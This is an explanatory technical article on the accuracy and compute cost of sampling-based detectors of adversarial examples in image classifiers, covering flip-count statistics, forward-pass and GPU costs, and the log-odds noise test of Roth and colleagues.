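# Cost and accuracy trade-offs in sampling-based detection of adversarial examples at scale

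## Adversarial examples and detectors that sample around an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns photographs. An attacker shifts a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled it correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence. Some researchers train networks to resist such changes. Others build detectors, programs that run beside the network and try to tell altered images from ordinary ones.

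Some detectors work by sampling. They make slightly changed copies of an image, run each copy through a network and check how the outputs behave. Each copy requires one forward pass (one run of an image through a network), so a detector that uses 50 copies does roughly fifty times the work of plain classification. The extra work hardly matters for a few test pictures, but for a collection of a million photographs, the number of copies (n from here on) largely determines whether the detector is practical.

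### Classifiers, budgets and attacks

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The class with the largest number is the predicted label.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example, which puts a numerical limit on how far it can be from the original image. For an image x that the classifier labels correctly, another valid image z is an adversarial example if the classifier labels z incorrectly and the distance between x and z is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

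Two common distances are L-infinity, the largest change to any single colour value, and L2, the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while researchers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so one step in the file equals 1/255. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attacker can therefore move every value by up to 8 steps, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by the full 8 steps gives an L2 distance of about 1.74.

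In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a large image classifier misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this to many small changes adding up. If a score is a weighted sum of d pixel values, an attacker who shifts every value by ε in the direction that raises the score will raise it by ε times d times the average size of a weight. The total therefore grows with d, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, their typical total is smaller by a factor of √d, which is about 55 for the small image above. A little random noise should therefore barely change the score of an unaltered image.

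Four attacks recur in tests of detectors:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, shifting every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the classifier's error.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one; Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about the strongest attack that gradients alone allow.
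- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that still produces the wrong label.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is a fixed bundle of four attacks, two of them refined versions of PGD, with no settings for the tester to get wrong.

### Two datasets of very different size

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and is small enough for quick experiments. ImageNet is used for large-scale tests. The version in common use has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, according to *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026). Researchers usually test on the validation images because the labels of the official test set are not public. Running a model on fifty copies of each image takes 2.5 million forward passes for the validation set and about 64 million for the training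 set.

ImageNet images are also larger. Networks commonly take them at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values, 49 times as many as in CIFAR-10. This gives an attacker more values to change, and smaller changes are enough. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) looked for the smallest L-infinity budget at which PGD fooled their networks almost every time, and settled on 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

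The classes also lie closer together. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists 120 dog breeds among them. A harmless change to a clean (unattacked) image can plausibly change the predicted label from one breed to a similar one, and a detector has to avoid flagging the image as adversarial when that happens.

### What a detector has to do

A robust classifier must still correctly label a picture of a cat after somebody has altered it. A detector only has to report that the picture was altered, without identifying what it shows. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes detectors as third parties that reject adversarial inputs and pass clean ones to the classifier. The classifier's owner can usually add a detector without retraining anything.

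When a detector flags an image, the system can refuse to answer or pass the case to a person. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025), which scores images by covering parts of them, suggests removing flagged images from the dataset. Roth and colleagues go further and try to recover the true label from the detector's measurements. The right choice depends a good deal on how often the detector is wrong, since refusing clean images makes the system less useful.

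### The procedure and its error rates

Sampling detectors differ in detail but share these steps:

1. Run the original image through the classifier and record the label and, where needed, the logits.
2. Make n changed copies of the image.
3. Run each copy through a network, either the same classifier or a second one.
4. Reduce the outputs to a score.
5. Compare the score with a threshold, and flag the image if it falls on the wrong side.

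In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence*, Kalita and Singh (2026) make six copies of each image: one rotated by two degrees, one brighter, one with more contrast, one blurred, one with weak noise and one recompressed as a JPEG. Classifying the copies and the original takes seven forward passes. On a laptop graphics card, the whole procedure took between 7.9 and 15.2 times as long as classifying the image once, so the delay can be longer than the number of passes suggests.

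The simplest score counts flips, which are copies whose predicted label differs from the original input's. The share of flips among n copies estimates the flip probability p(x), the chance that a random copy of image x flips, and the estimate becomes more precise as n grows. Calibration sets the threshold by measuring the score on known images before the detector is used. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images, which requires only clean images for calibration.

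Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial examples the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images it flags. Suppose a detector makes ten copies of each of eight images. The four clean images produce 0, 0, 1 and 3 flips, and the four adversarial images produce 2, 5, 7 and 9. A threshold of four flips or more flags three of the four adversarial images and no clean ones, so the TPR is 75% and the FPR is 0%. Lowering the threshold to two flips or more flags all four adversarial images and one clean image, so the TPR rises to 100% and the FPR to 25%.

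The AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean image. The eight images form 16 such pairs, and the adversarial example scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUC is 0.94. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means clean images tend to score higher than adversarial ones.

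A detector with a good AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial, a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% catches 99 attacks and raises 999 false alarms. This is why detection papers report TPR at a low, fixed FPR, and why a small rise in FPR from using fewer copies can matter more than it seems to.

### Why the surroundings give an attack away

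Many attacks stop at a point that the classifier gets wrong, even though it still assigns most nearby points to the true class. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, describe some adversarial examples as lying in "low probability pockets", which are small, misclassified regions with little training data inside another class's region.

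On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues found that with PGD at 8/255, the distance from an attacked image to its original was only about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. When they added small to moderate noise to attacked images, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other alternative to the wrong label. They also plotted the average prediction around attacked images and found the wrong label confined to a narrow cone, with the true class on the sides.

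In the same experiments, noise raised the probability of the true class but did not make it the most probable class, so a majority vote over noisy copies would generally not restore the right label. However, the noise shifted the model's output in a consistent direction, and a score that measures this shift can detect adversarial examples that counting labels would miss.

Kalita and Singh found that, on clean images, copies add little to what the classifier's own confidence already provides. They proved that a copy can flip only if the margin, the gap between the two largest logits, is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. A flip therefore reflects both how confident the classifier was and how far the copy moved its output. Among clean images with similar margins, the size of that movement separated correct predictions from mistakes with an AUC of 0.515, barely better than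 chance. Plain softmax confidence, which takes one forward pass, found ordinary mistakes better than their seven-pass score did. Attacks change this, because an attack such as PGD drives up confidence in the wrong class and makes confidence misleading.

### Kinds of copy and kinds of score

Random noise is the easiest way to make altered copies of an image, since a program can draw any number of samples and the statistics are simple. Augmentation uses changes already common in training, such as rotation, blur or a shift in colour. These can disrupt an attacker's carefully placed pixel changes while leaving the subject recognisable. A detector can also change the image only along chosen components, such as a few directions in the space of pixel values. It may then need fewer copies, provided that attacked and clean images behave differently along those directions.

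Scores use different amounts of information from each pass. The share of flips uses only the labels and is coarse, since with six copies it can take only seven values. The mean change in the logits captures movement even when no label changes. A third approach uses the internal representation, which is the list of numbers the network computes for an image before choosing a class, and measures how close the copies' representations stay to the original's. He et al. combine this kind of similarity with agreement between labels.

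Kalita and Singh compared several scores on 14 CIFAR-10 networks under PGD, with an attacker who ignored the detector. Their combined score averages the share of labels that stayed the same with a measure of how little the confidence changed. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing clean images from attacked ones.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, no copies | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
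| Share of labels kept, six copies | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Combined score, six copies | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Combined score, the noise copy only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Shift of the internal representation, six copies | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

At every number of forward passes tested, using the internal representation instead of the labels raised the AUC by at least 0.15. Choosing a better score can therefore improve detection as much as adding many extra copies.

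In the noise row, the AUC fell to 0.061 at 8/255, which shows that the choice of copy matters. Using only one copy makes the detector less reliable, but that alone would pull the AUC towards 0.5, not far below it. The noise was too mild. Its standard deviation was 0.01, about two and a half steps out of 255, and attacked images kept their labels and confidence under it better than clean images did. More copies with the same noise would have measured this difference more precisely without making it a useful sign of an attack.

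### What the attacker knows

All the figures above come from attacks on the classifier alone. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge an attacker can have about the detector. An attacker with zero knowledge is unaware of the detector. One with limited knowledge knows the type of detector but not its exact design or training data, and has to estimate them. One with perfect knowledge has all the details and can use them to design the attack. A detector-aware attack is one designed with knowledge of both the classifier and the detector.

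Papers define "white-box" and "gray-box" attacks differently, so two papers that both report white-box results may have tested quite different things. "White-box" often means only that the attacker can see inside the classifier. Roth and colleagues use it this way for their standard PGD tests, which don't take the detector into account. He and colleagues reserve "white-box" for attackers who also know the detector, and use "gray-box" for those who know only the classifier. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' survey, a gray-box attacker knows the classifier's training data but not its architecture.

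An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that fools the classifier and keeps its wrong label in the copies the detector samples. This removes the instability that the detector relies on. Kalita and Singh tried such an attack on their own detector and pushed its AUC far below 0.5, although at that setting few of the attacked images still fooled the classifier.

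## How the number of copies sets error and cost

When an attacker ignores the detector, each image has a flip probability p(x) that depends on the image, the network and the kind of noise. The detector can only estimate this probability from n copies, and a better estimate requires more forward passes. A fairly short calculation gives both the gain in accuracy and the number of extra passes.

### Two sources of spread

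Let K be the number of flips among n copies of image x, and let S = K/n be the share of flips. If each copy gets independent noise, each flips independently with probability p(x). For that image, S then has mean p(x) and variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/n, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

A detector judges many images, and p(x) differs from one to the next. The law of total variance splits the overall variance of S into the variance between the images' own averages and the average variance within an image:

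Var(S) = Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/n

E stands for the average over images. The second term is sampling noise. It falls in proportion to 1/n, so halving the typical sampling error takes four times as many copies. The first term is real variation between images. It does not depend on n, and it would remain even if the detector used the exact value of p(x) for every image.

The formula applies separately to clean and adversarial images. It also applies to any other score that averages a number over copies, such as the mean change in the logits. For these scores, the image's true mean replaces p(x), and the variance across copies replaces p(x)(1 − p(x)).

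It assumes that the copies are random draws of the same kind. Most of Kalita and Singh's six copies are not, since a rotation by two degrees gives the same result every time. Adding a seventh kind of change to their set would add a new measurement, while adding a seventh noisy copy to six others makes an existing measurement more precise.

### An illustration with two flip probabilities

In a hypothetical detector, the flip probability p(x) is 0.05 for every clean image and 0.40 for every adversarial image. Because p(x) is constant within each group, all the errors come from sampling noise.

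With five copies, suppose the detector flags an image that shows two flips or more. A clean image escapes if it shows no flips or one, which has probability 0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.774 + 0.204 = 0.977. The FPR is therefore 2.3%. An adversarial image escapes with probability 0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 0.078 + 0.259 = 0.337, so the TPR is 66%. The same calculation for 20 and 50 copies, at several thresholds, gives this table:

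| Copies | Flag at | FPR | TPR | False alarms per million clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 flips | 2.3% | 66.3% | 22,600 |
| 5 | 3 flips | 0.12% | 31.7% | 1,160 |
| 5 | 4 flips | 0.003% | 8.7% | 30 |
| 20 | 4 flips | 1.6% | 98.4% | 15,900 |
| 20 | 5 flips | 0.26% | 94.9% | 2,570 |
| 20 | 6 flips | 0.033% | 87.4% | 330 |
| 50 | 7 flips | 1.2% | over 99.9% | 11,800 |
| 50 | 9 flips | 0.076% | 99.98% | 760 |
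| 50 | 10 flips | 0.016% | 99.92% | 160 |

Going from 5 copies to 20 turns a poor detector into a good one. Going from 20 to 50 hardly changes the TPR at an FPR of 1% or 2%, because the TPR is already above 98%. At an FPR below 0.1%, however, the same increase raises the TPR from 87% to nearly 100%.

Comparing the gap between the two groups with the sampling spread gives a rough picture of how separation improves with n. The gap is 0.35 for any n, while the standard deviation of S is 0.22/√n for clean images and 0.49/√n for adversarial ones. The gap is about 1.1 times the sum of the two standard deviations at n = 5, 2.2 times at n = 20 and 3.5 times at n = 50. Halving the gap would require about four times as many copies for the same separation, so a kind of noise that widens the gap can greatly reduce the number of passes needed.

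### Why accuracy levels off

In the illustration, the errors shrink towards zero as n grows. Real detectors stop improving sooner because images differ in how easily their copies' labels flip. Some clean photographs lie close to the border between two dog breeds, so their copies flip easily. Some attacks push an image so far into the wrong class that its copies rarely flip.

Suppose that 1% of the clean images in the illustration have a flip probability of 0.40, like a typical attack, and 5% of the adversarial images have a flip probability of 0.05, like a typical clean image. The first term of the formula is then 0.0012 for clean images, regardless of n. The table shows the second term and the two error rates as n grows.

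| Copies | Flag at | Sampling variance, clean images | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 flips | 0.0099 | 2.90% | 63.1% |
| 20 | 4 flips | 0.0025 | 2.56% | 93.6% |
| 50 | 10 flips | 0.0010 | 1.01% | 94.9% |
| 256 | 52 flips | 0.0002 | 1.00% | 95.0% |

The two terms are equal at about 41 copies. Beyond that, most of the spread among clean images comes from real differences between them, and more copies mainly measure that spread more precisely. Going from 50 copies to 256 takes five times as much compute and raises the TPR by about a tenth of a percentage point. No threshold removes this limit. Flagging only images with 40% flips or more would cut the FPR to about half a percent but miss about half of the attacks.

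As n grows, S approaches p(x), so the detector's AUC approaches the AUC that p(x) itself would give, which is 0.97 in this example. This limit is below 1 only when the range of flip probabilities for clean images overlaps the range for adversarial ones. If the clean probabilities ranged from 0 to 0.1 and the adversarial ones from 0.3 to 0.9, enough copies would separate the groups perfectly despite the variation between images.

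Measurements on related detectors show the same flattening. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) looks for trojaned inputs, which carry a hidden trigger that someone has trained the network to associate with a particular label. It blends copies of the incoming image with clean images and measures how uncertain the network's predictions are. The trigger keeps producing the same label, so unusually stable predictions indicate a trojaned input. Gao, Xu and colleagues varied the number of copies from 2 to 100 on a dataset of traffic signs and found that about ten were enough to separate the trojaned images they tested from the clean ones without error.

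They also propose a way to choose n without any attacked images. The user raises n until the standard deviation of clean images' scores no longer falls much. The standard deviation levels off because the sampling term in the variance formula becomes small compared with the variation between images. However, this rule can't show whether attacked images score differently enough to be caught.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found that detection levelled off later with a different kind of sampling. They repeatedly make small random changes to the network's weights, rather than to the image, and record how the error on each image varies. On one CIFAR-10 network with a trigger, detection was unstable below 100 draws and settled after about 250. Each draw starts from the previous one, so neighbouring draws are similar and add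 less new information than independent copies would.

*SpaNN* (2025) finds adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns stuck onto part of an image. It applies several cut-offs, called saliency thresholds, to the strength of the network's internal activity and combines the results. On ImageNet and on a set of street photographs, ten cut-offs gave a good balance between accuracy and computing time. This number and the other two do not carry over to an adversarial-example detector that adds noise, because the point at which extra copies stop helping depends on the ratio between the two terms. That ratio changes with the network, the attack and the noise.

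### Coarse thresholds and very low false positive rates

With n copies, the share of flips can take only n + 1 values, so the detector has few thresholds to choose from. With a single copy, the only useful rule is to flag any image whose copy flips. In the first illustration, that rule gives an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 40%, and the only stricter setting is to flag nothing.

With five copies, the available false positive rates (FPRs) are 22.6%, 2.3%, 0.12%, 0.003% and one in about three million. An operator who wants 1% has to choose between 2.3%, where the TPR is 66%, and 0.12%, where it is 32%. A detector with few copies can therefore reach a very low FPR, but only by missing most attacks.

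To reach an FPR of 1%, the operator could flag every image with three or more flips and a random 41% of those with exactly two. This gives a TPR of 46%, while the same method with 20 copies gives about 97% at the same FPR. Random flagging is awkward in practice because two images with identical results can get different verdicts. Scores built on logits avoid this problem because they can take any value, although they are still noisy with few copies.

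Hard clean images make detectors with the fewest copies less accurate. In the second illustration, 1% of clean images flip as often as attacks do. A five-copy detector that requires all five copies to flip still flags about 100 clean images in a million, and it catches only 1% of attacks.

Researchers often compare detectors at an FPR of 1%, following the advice in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) to report at least the TPR at that rate. With a 1% FPR, a service that receives a million clean images a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. If a person needed ten seconds to check each one, this would take almost 28 hours of work every day.

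When attacks are rare, a lower FPR greatly increases the share of alarms that are real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one interaction in 1,000 is an attack and a defence stops 90% of attacks. Cutting its false alarms from 1% of harmless interactions to 0.1% raises the share of interventions that are correct from 8.3% to 47.4%.

Recent work aims for error rates well below 1%. *VoteAlign* (2026) describes a detector that combines three small trained modules, which reuse features the classifier has already computed. It detected 99.97% of successful attacks by a 40-step version of PGD, with 27 false alarms per 100,000 normal inputs. TTP, a rival detector, caught 95.56% with 89 false alarms. In the first illustration, a detector that counts flips would need between 50 and 60 copies to match *VoteAlign*, and real images would fit the illustration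 less neatly.

The number of clean images available for calibration also limits how accurately an operator can set the detection threshold. If the detector should flag only 0.01% of clean images, a calibration set of 50,000 images provides just five scores to set the threshold, and a set of 5,000 is too small because 0.01% of it is less than one image. Detectors that calibrate separately for each pair of classes, such as the log-odds noise test, have far fewer images for each calibration.

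An operator can extrapolate instead. Gao and colleagues fit a normal (bell-shaped) curve to the clean scores and read the threshold off the curve. For one trigger on images of handwritten digits, a target FPR of 0.05% gave a threshold below zero, but their score cannot be negative. They used 100 copies per image, so a larger n would probably not have helped much.

### Counting passes and operations

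A detector that makes n copies of an image needs n + 1 passes, one for each copy and one for the original. With 256 copies, the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet require 12.8 million passes for the copies and another 50,000 for the originals. The training set would need about 328 million passes for the copies.

The number of operations in one pass depends on the network. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists it for dozens of ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50, a standard network with 25.6 million weights, takes 4.09 billion operations per pass. The table multiplies some of these figures by 12.8 million passes.

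| Network | Operations per pass | Total for 12.8 million passes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.22 billion | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| ResNet-50 | 4.09 billion | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| ViT-B/16 | 17.56 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| ViT-H/14, most expensive version | 1,016.72 billion | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The total grows by a factor of about 4,600 from the first network to the last, far more than the factor of 256 from one copy to 256. A detector could run about 18 copies through MobileNetV3-Large with the compute needed for one ResNet-50 pass, provided that flips on the smaller network also reveal attacks.

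Comparing such figures between papers requires care because authors count operations differently. A network spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. PyTorch's figures count each multiplication and addition together as one operation, while other sources count them as two. *DVFS-Aware DNN Inference on GPUs* (2025) gives 23.11 billion operations for ResNet-152, which PyTorch lists at 11.51 billion. The count can also be inconsistent within a single project. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) tried to replicate an earlier study of computing time and found the factor of two in that study's written formula but not in its code.

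### Why passes do not equal time

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, do thousands of calculations at once, so a single small image often leaves much of the chip idle. Programs therefore process images in batches. Copies of one image are easy to batch because they all go through the same network and no copy depends on another's result.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on an older GPU. An ordinary run on one traffic-sign image took 4.63 milliseconds. Running ten copies took 6.03 milliseconds, about 1.3 times as long, and making the copies took another 0.1. If the time grew linearly with the number of copies, each extra copy added only about 0.15 milliseconds, and nearly all of the original 4.63 was fixed overhead. Kalita and Singh's seven passes, by contrast, took more than seven times as long as one. Something besides the passes must have taken time,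 and preparing the altered copies is a likely cause.

Extra copies add little time until the chip is full. After that, doubling the number of copies roughly doubles the running time. Large networks and large images fill a chip sooner, so batching helps less with ImageNet than with the small images in Gao and colleagues' test.

Operation counts only roughly predict how long even a single pass takes. Barba Roque and Cruz timed individual layers on a consumer GPU, running each configuration 2,000 times, and found that layers with the same number of operations took different times. Increasing the image area slowed the chip less than enlarging the filters (the small grids of weights that a layer slides across the image), and the times sometimes jumped or oscillated as a layer grew. *Local Zero-Shot Latency Prediction for Low-End GPUs* (2026) compared ways of predicting the speed of 21 devices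 and found that scaling by operation counts gave poor estimates, partly because moving data in and out of memory can take longer than the arithmetic.

These differences matter less when the network and chip are fixed, because every copy goes through the same layers. They matter more when comparing two detectors that use different networks, or when converting one paper's pass count into an expected time on another machine.

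#### Memory

A batch also has to fit into the GPU's memory. At four bytes per colour value, an ImageNet image takes 0.6 megabytes, so 256 copies take 154 megabytes. The network's intermediate values, called activations, take more. The largest set in ResNet-50 has about 800,000 values per image, or 3.2 megabytes, so 256 copies take 820 megabytes. All the copies share the network's weights, which take about 100 megabytes.

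*CARB* (2026) found a similar pattern when it looked for features that predict the computing resources image networks use. Peak memory had a correlation of 0.97 with the size of the largest activation but only 0.60 with the number of operations. Running time had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of operations. A detector's designer therefore has to check memory separately, because a network with few operations can still have large activations.

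A data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can easily hold 256 copies in ResNet-50. On a smaller device, the detector can run eight batches of 32 and keep a tally of flips between them. Its memory use then stays the same however many copies it uses, but it runs somewhat slower.

#### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time until one image is judged, and throughput is the number of images judged per second. Larger batches usually raise throughput, but each image must wait for its whole batch to finish. *Primitive-Driven Acceleration of Hyperdimensional Computing for Real-Time Image Classification* (2026) attributes GPUs' low throughput on small batches to the time needed to start each calculation and to idle parts of the chip.

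NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists throughput and latency for ViT Base, which is in the same family as ViT-B/16. In batches of 2,048, a B200 GPU processes 9,366 inputs per second with a latency of 219 milliseconds, and the older H100 processes 4,992 with a latency of 410 milliseconds. The L40S, a less powerful card, processes 1,661 per second in batches of 1,024.

At those speeds, the 12.8 million passes would take about 23 minutes on the B200, 43 minutes on the H100 and a little over two hours on the L40S. The training set would take the B200 almost ten hours. At the efficiency NVIDIA lists, the B200 would use about 0.36 kilowatt-hours on the validation set. NVIDIA ran its tests under favourable conditions, with artificial input data, eight-bit arithmetic and heavily optimised software. Loading real photographs and making the copies would add to the times.

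A batch of 2,048 holds 256 copies each of eight images and would take 219 milliseconds, so the B200 could check about 37 images per second. A million images a day averages 11.6 per second. If the images arrived evenly, one B200 could check them all and be busy about a third of the time with 256 copies per image, or about 6% of the time with 50.

A large company may well be able to afford that. A phone, a car or a service that already runs its GPUs near capacity has much less spare computing power. Choosing n separately for each image can reduce the average number of passes, but a detector that checks the first results before running more copies has to work in smaller batches.

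### A hundred passes in 3 milliseconds

In an April 2026 paper, Lyons Keenan and colleagues timed their detector against two others. They measured all the times on one H100 with a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The last column shows the time divided by the number of passes.

| Method | Passes or draws per image | Time per image | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 100 passes | 3 ms | 0.03 ms |
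| TeCo | 75 passes | 64 ms | 0.85 ms |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 2,000 draws | 120 ms | 0.06 ms |
| The same, shortened | 250 draws | about 15 ms | 0.06 ms |

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, which makes fewer passes than STRIP but takes 21 times as long. TeCo damages the image in various ways, such as blurring it, at several severities, and checks whether the network withstands the different kinds of damage about equally well. The table does not break down the times, but damaging the images most likely accounts for the difference, since blending two pictures, as STRIP does, takes almost no time. Smaller batches could also slow TeCo down.

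The count of 75 passes is uncertain. In the paper's description of the experiments, TeCo uses five kinds of damage at five levels, which would make 25 copies. A count of 75 would require fifteen kinds. If the timing run used 25 copies, each of TeCo's passes took about 2.6 milliseconds, and the contrast with STRIP is even larger.

All three methods mainly detect backdoors (also called trojans), so the table does not rank detectors of adversarial examples. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, where it reached an AUC of 0.982 against PGD and 0.972 against AutoAttack. They used a version that compares all the test images with one another, which a service that judges each image as it arrives could not do.

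Their time per image is also an average over a large job. The detector processed 12,000 images together in about 25 minutes, or roughly 0.12 seconds each. It changes the network's weights 2,000 times and runs every image after each change, so no image gets its final score until the last change is done. The latency in that job was therefore close to 25 minutes. A smaller job would finish sooner, but it would still have to go through all 2,000 changes in order. Copies of an image don't have to be run in order, so a detector that uses them can run them all at once if the chip has enough capacity.

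## The log-odds noise test: 256 copies for each kind of noise

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth and colleagues test each image with 256 noisy copies for every kind and strength of noise they use. They measure how noise changes the gaps between logits instead of counting flips.

### Log-odds and how noise changes them

For an image x, let f_y(x) be the logit of the predicted class y and f_z(x) the logit of another class z. Their log-odds are the difference f_z(x) − f_y(x), which equals the logarithm of z's softmax probability divided by y's. Log-odds of −5 therefore mean that class z has about 1/148 of the probability of class y. The log-odds are negative for every z, because the predicted class has the largest logit, and they rise towards zero as z's logit approaches y's.

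Adding noise η to the image changes the log-odds by

g_yz(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

Noise should raise the log-odds a little on a clean image, because it makes the network slightly less certain. On an attacked image, noise partly undoes the attack, so the log-odds of the true class rise much more.

The normal size of the rise depends on the two classes. Noise may often make a dog look a little more like a cat and hardly ever more like a truck. For each ordered pair of classes, Roth and colleagues compute the mean μ_yz and standard deviation σ_yz of the change, using clean training images of class y and many draws of noise. They then standardise the change as (g_yz − μ_yz)/σ_yz. The order matters because the statistics for dog–cat come from pictures of dogs and those for cat–dog come from pictures of cats.

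The detector averages the standardised change over the copies and flags the image if the average reaches the threshold τ_yz for at least one class z.

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the network labels it a dog. The numbers below are invented.

| | Cat | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds against dog, without noise | −5 | −11 |
| Average log-odds with noise | −1 | −8.5 |
| Change | 4 | 2.5 |
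| Usual change for clean dogs (mean, standard deviation) | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1.5 |
| Standardised change | 3.5 | 1 |

With a threshold of 2.5 for both pairs, the detector flags the image because of the cat score. The average log-odds are still negative, so "dog" remains ahead, and a detector based on counting flips might register few or none. The table also suggests that the true label is "cat", the class furthest above its threshold. Roth and colleagues recovered labels more accurately by training a small classifier on all the standardised scores, which adds no forward passes.

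### The adversarial cone

If the log-odds were a linear function of the pixel values, noise centred on zero would not shift them on average, because the rises and falls would cancel out. A consistent shift therefore requires the function to be curved, so that the log-odds of the true class rise in most directions away from the attacked image.

The narrow cone that Roth and colleagues found around attacked images fits this shape. To map it, they drew a straight line from an original image through its attacked version and beyond. At points along the line, they added many random vectors, each at right angles to the attack and about as long as it, and averaged the probability of the true class over them.

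Attacked images were slightly farther from a class boundary than the originals. The nearest boundary in any direction was at an L2 distance of 0.37 from attacked images and 0.27 from the originals. On the path from an original image to its attacked version, the network's label changed 43% of the way along on average. These measurements rule out a simpler explanation for the shift, that attacked images lie unusually close to a boundary.

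The cone also shows up in the network's internal representation. An attack moved an image's representation much further than random noise of the same size did, and more directly from the true class towards the wrong one. When the researchers added noise to attacked images, their representations moved back along that direction. The same noise moved the representations of clean images less, even along whichever direction between classes they moved most.

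Extra copies average out only the random part of the change in log-odds. If the consistent part is large, a few copies may be enough. Roth and colleagues do not establish which families of networks behave this way.

### Detection rates on eight networks

Roth and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks against PGD at 8/255 and five ImageNet networks at 2/255. The attack ran for 20 steps. In a separate check, detection stayed nearly constant between 10 and 1,000 steps. The accuracy columns show how often each network labelled images correctly without the detector.

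| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 96.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer network | 93.8% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer network | 73.5% | 14.5% | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 76.5% | 7.2% | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 77.0% | 7.2% | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
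| ImageNet | VGG11 | 70.1% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 73.3% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 99.9% |

The researchers aimed for a false positive rate below 1%, but two networks exceeded that limit. At the rates for the ImageNet networks, 50,000 clean images would produce between 150 and 950 false alarms.

Detection was better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker could change each pixel only a quarter as much. The total change to an ImageNet image can still be larger because the image has many more values. Changing all of them by 2/255 gives an L2 distance of about 3.0, compared with 1.7 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, stronger attacks were also easier to detect.

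The small trained classifier restored most of the lost accuracy. With it, the wide ResNet labelled 92.7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

*Feature squeezing*, an older detector that needs much less computation, compares the network's output for an image with its output for simplified versions, such as ones with fewer colours. Roth and colleagues cite a published TPR of 64% at an FPR of 5% for feature squeezing against PGD on ImageNet. That result comes from a different network, but it is far enough below the log-odds test's TPR to suggest that the extra sampling improves detection.

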